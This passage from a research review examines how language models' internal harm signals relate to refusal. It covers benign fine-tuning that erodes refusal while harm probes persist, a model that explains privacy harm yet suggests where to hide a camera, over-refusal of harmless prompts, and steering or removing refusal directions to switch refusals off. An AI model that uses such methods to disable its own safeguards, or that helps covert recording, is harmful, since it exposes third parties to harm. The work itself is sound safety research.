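Zhao, Huang and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests and report that the models' internal harm signal barely changed. If refusal and recognition were one signal, this training should have damaged both. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal, possibly because the model forgets the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

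*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models were fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, code, arithmetic problems and medical questions. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

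The team trained harm probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. This is stricter than training new probes, which could find harm information even if the model had started to represent it differently. They then calculated

Retention = *d′* in the fine-tuned model / *d′* in the original model,

where *d′*, or sensitivity, comes from the means and spread of the probe scores. A retention of 1 means that the old probe separates the two groups as well as before. The table gives medians for versions in which refusal weakened and for those in which it did not.

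| Probe | Request's last token, weakened | Request's last token, not weakened | Prompt's last token, weakened | Prompt's last token, not weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, unchanged probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harm, newly trained probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Harm, XSTest prompts | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Harm, prompts from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
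| Length of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the end of the request, the harm signal remained in all 138 versions, including one that answered 92 percent of harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, just before the reply, it shrank where refusal had weakened. In all eight models, every version with weakened refusal retained less of the harm signal than any version without. Fine-tuning changes what the model computes at this point whether or not it affects refusal, so the probe for length serves as a control. The length signal tracked refusal much less closely than the harm signal did.

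For example, the original Llama-3.1-8B refused when asked how to rob a bank. On the probe's scale, where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1, this request scored 1.02 at the end of the prompt. After the model was trained on everyday instructions, the score fell to 0.52 and the model answered. When it was trained on arithmetic problems instead, the score stayed at 1.01 and the model still refused.

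Fine-tuning seems to weaken the path from recognition to refusal more for some requests than for others. If it simply raised the threshold on the original scale, the fine-tuned models should answer the requests that had scored lowest in the original model. But Cao and colleagues found that the original model's scores barely distinguished the harmful requests each fine-tuned model answered from those it still refused, with median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.68 across models. Scores from the fine-tuned model did much better, at 0.70 to 0.96. In the tool-use results, by contrast, a higher threshold explained much of the change.

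The signal also began to change early. In fine-tuning runs that ended with weakened refusal, retention at the end of the prompt fell to 0.50 in the first eighth of training and finished at 0.45. Harmful compliance rose by only 9 of its eventual 22 percentage points in that first eighth. One would expect this order if the weaker signal caused the weaker refusals, but Cao and colleagues did not intervene on either signal and make no causal claim.

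The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so some of the near-perfect separation between them reflects differences between the sources. On harmful requests from new sources, the original models' probes flagged 27 to 51 percent as harmful at the end of the request and 97 to 99 percent at the end of the prompt. On OR-Bench-Hard's harmless prompts, they flagged 1 to 6 percent at the end of the request and 47 to 83 percent at the end of the prompt. The signal at the end of the prompt thus resembles a tendency to refuse, including over-refusal, while probes at the end of the request flag fewer requests of both kinds.

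These results make it unlikely that refusal weakens because the model no longer recognises what is harmful. But refusal may never have depended on the harm signals that survive, and the same is true of the harm signals in base models.

### Do models refuse when they can explain the harm?

Researchers can also ask a model what it understands and compare its answer with its behaviour. Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, did this with 2,902 harmful requests to an assistant that receives video from a user's camera, as smart glasses allow. Each request combines a short first-person video with a spoken question, such as one asking for help secretly recording another person.

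In separate prompts, the team asked each model what the user wanted to do, whether doing it could cause harm, who would be harmed, and how. Another language model compared the replies with reference answers. The team counted a request as understood if the tested model identified the intended action and scored at least 3 out of 5 on the harm. On a sample of 225 replies, this measure agreed well with human judgements.

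Across nine models, the refusal rate was 50.2 percent for requests that the model understood and 24.4 percent for the others. Refusals here include safe replies that withhold the harmful help without explicitly declining. The table shows each model's rates, calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Requests understood | Refused if understood | Refused if not understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 83% | 88% | 65% |
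| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 51% | 30% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48% | 63% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 47% | 30% | 18% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 40% | 42% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 31% | 23% | 9% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| VITA-1.5 | 14% | 31% | 25% |

The pooled difference of 26 percentage points overstates how much understanding matters within a model. Muse Spark both understands and refuses most requests, so it supplies a large share of the cases that are both understood and refused. The difference within each model averages about 16 points across the nine models, and in Baichuan it is only 2.

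Even that difference could arise without understanding causing refusal, because some kinds of harm may be easier both to explain and to refuse. For example, requests that endangered the user were the least understood in every model and among the most often answered in many. A better test would compare requests that differ only in how clearly they reveal the harm.

Gemini shows the clearest gap between explaining harm and refusing. It explained why the secret recording would violate someone's privacy, then suggested places to hide the camera. But the question about possible harm may have prompted Gemini to consider it, and the model might not have made that judgement while answering the original request. A refusal without a correct explanation is also ambiguous, because a model can notice that something is wrong but misidentify the intended action or the victim.

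### Does refusal begin before safety training?

Models could separate harm from refusal because they learn the two at different stages. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) challenged the common assumption that refusal comes only from chat training. They gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and counted replies that opened with stock refusal phrases. The base models refused 48 percent on average, and their chat versions refused 90 percent. Both groups refused 3 percent of harmless requests.

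Adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base versions of Qwen and Gemma increased refusals, and removing it nearly eliminated them. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthened a mechanism that these two base models already had.

LLaMA 1 behaved differently. Its base model also refused about half of the harmful requests, but removing a refusal direction did not stop the refusals. Adding the direction computed from the base model often produced what the team calls "incompetent refusals", in which the model says it does not understand or cannot help. Chat training may have given this model a partly new refusal mechanism.

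The age of the models may explain the difference. Developers trained Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 after ChatGPT's release, so their training text may include its refusals. It may also include filtered or synthetic text. LLaMA 1's training text came almost entirely from before ChatGPT. LLaMA 1 is also less capable, which could account for some of its odd replies. Imitation of ChatGPT cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia 12B, trained on an older public collection of text, refused 13 percent of harmful requests, according to a comment under the post. A base model continuing a dialogue with an assistant may refuse because assistants in its training text sometimes do.

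Reblitz-Richardson's results for OLMo-3 seem to point the other way. The difference between harmful and harmless requests in the base model, which the paper treats as a precursor of refusal, had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the final model's refusal direction. This is low, although random directions with a similar distribution rarely exceeded 0.07. The similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 through late pre-training, so the precursor was not gradually turning into the final direction. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training largely built refusal anew.

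The refusal direction changed much more than the moral subspace between pre-training and post-training, with a cosine of 0.155 compared with 0.757. To support its claim, the paper instead contrasts 0.155 with a cosine of 0.999 for the moral subspace. This overstates the difference, because the 0.999 figure compares checkpoints within pre-training, where the refusal precursor was just as stable.

A low cosine is also compatible with the precursor surviving intact. Suppose the base model's direction is **t**, and post-training adds a perpendicular component **w** that helps to start refusals. The cosine between **t** and **t** + **w** is

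|**t**| / √(|**t**|² + |**w**|²).

The cosine equals 0.155 if **w** is about 6.4 times as long as **t**. The final direction would then contain the whole precursor plus a much larger addition. A new mechanism that only slightly resembles the old one could give the same cosine.

The two findings are compatible. Kissane and colleagues show that some base models refuse, and that in two of them a direction from the chat model controls those refusals. Reblitz-Richardson shows that in a different model the direction changes greatly during post-training. Cheng and colleagues found that steering vectors with cosines as low as 0.10 can work through the same later components, so a direction can change greatly and still act through an old mechanism. LLaMA 1 shows that a base model can refuse without using the same mechanism as its chat version.

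*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* compares 18 base models with their chat versions. Harm was no easier to detect after post-training, but in all 18 pairs the chat model's MLPs added more refusal evidence for harmful requests than the base model's did. The median share of the MLPs' positive contribution that came from the last quarter of the network rose from 23 percent to 64 percent. Post-training seems to build mostly on the model's existing ability to recognise harm and to strengthen the later steps that turn recognition into refusal.

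Maruyama and Pace found that OLMo-3's harm directions partly carry over from pre-training to the final model. The directions changed most between the base model and the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from example replies, but those from late in pre-training still had a modest effect on the final model's refusals. Directions from after post-training had a much larger effect. Adding OLMo-3's final refusal direction to its base model, and then removing it, would show whether the mechanism that Kissane and colleagues found in Qwen and Gemma also exists in OLMo-3.
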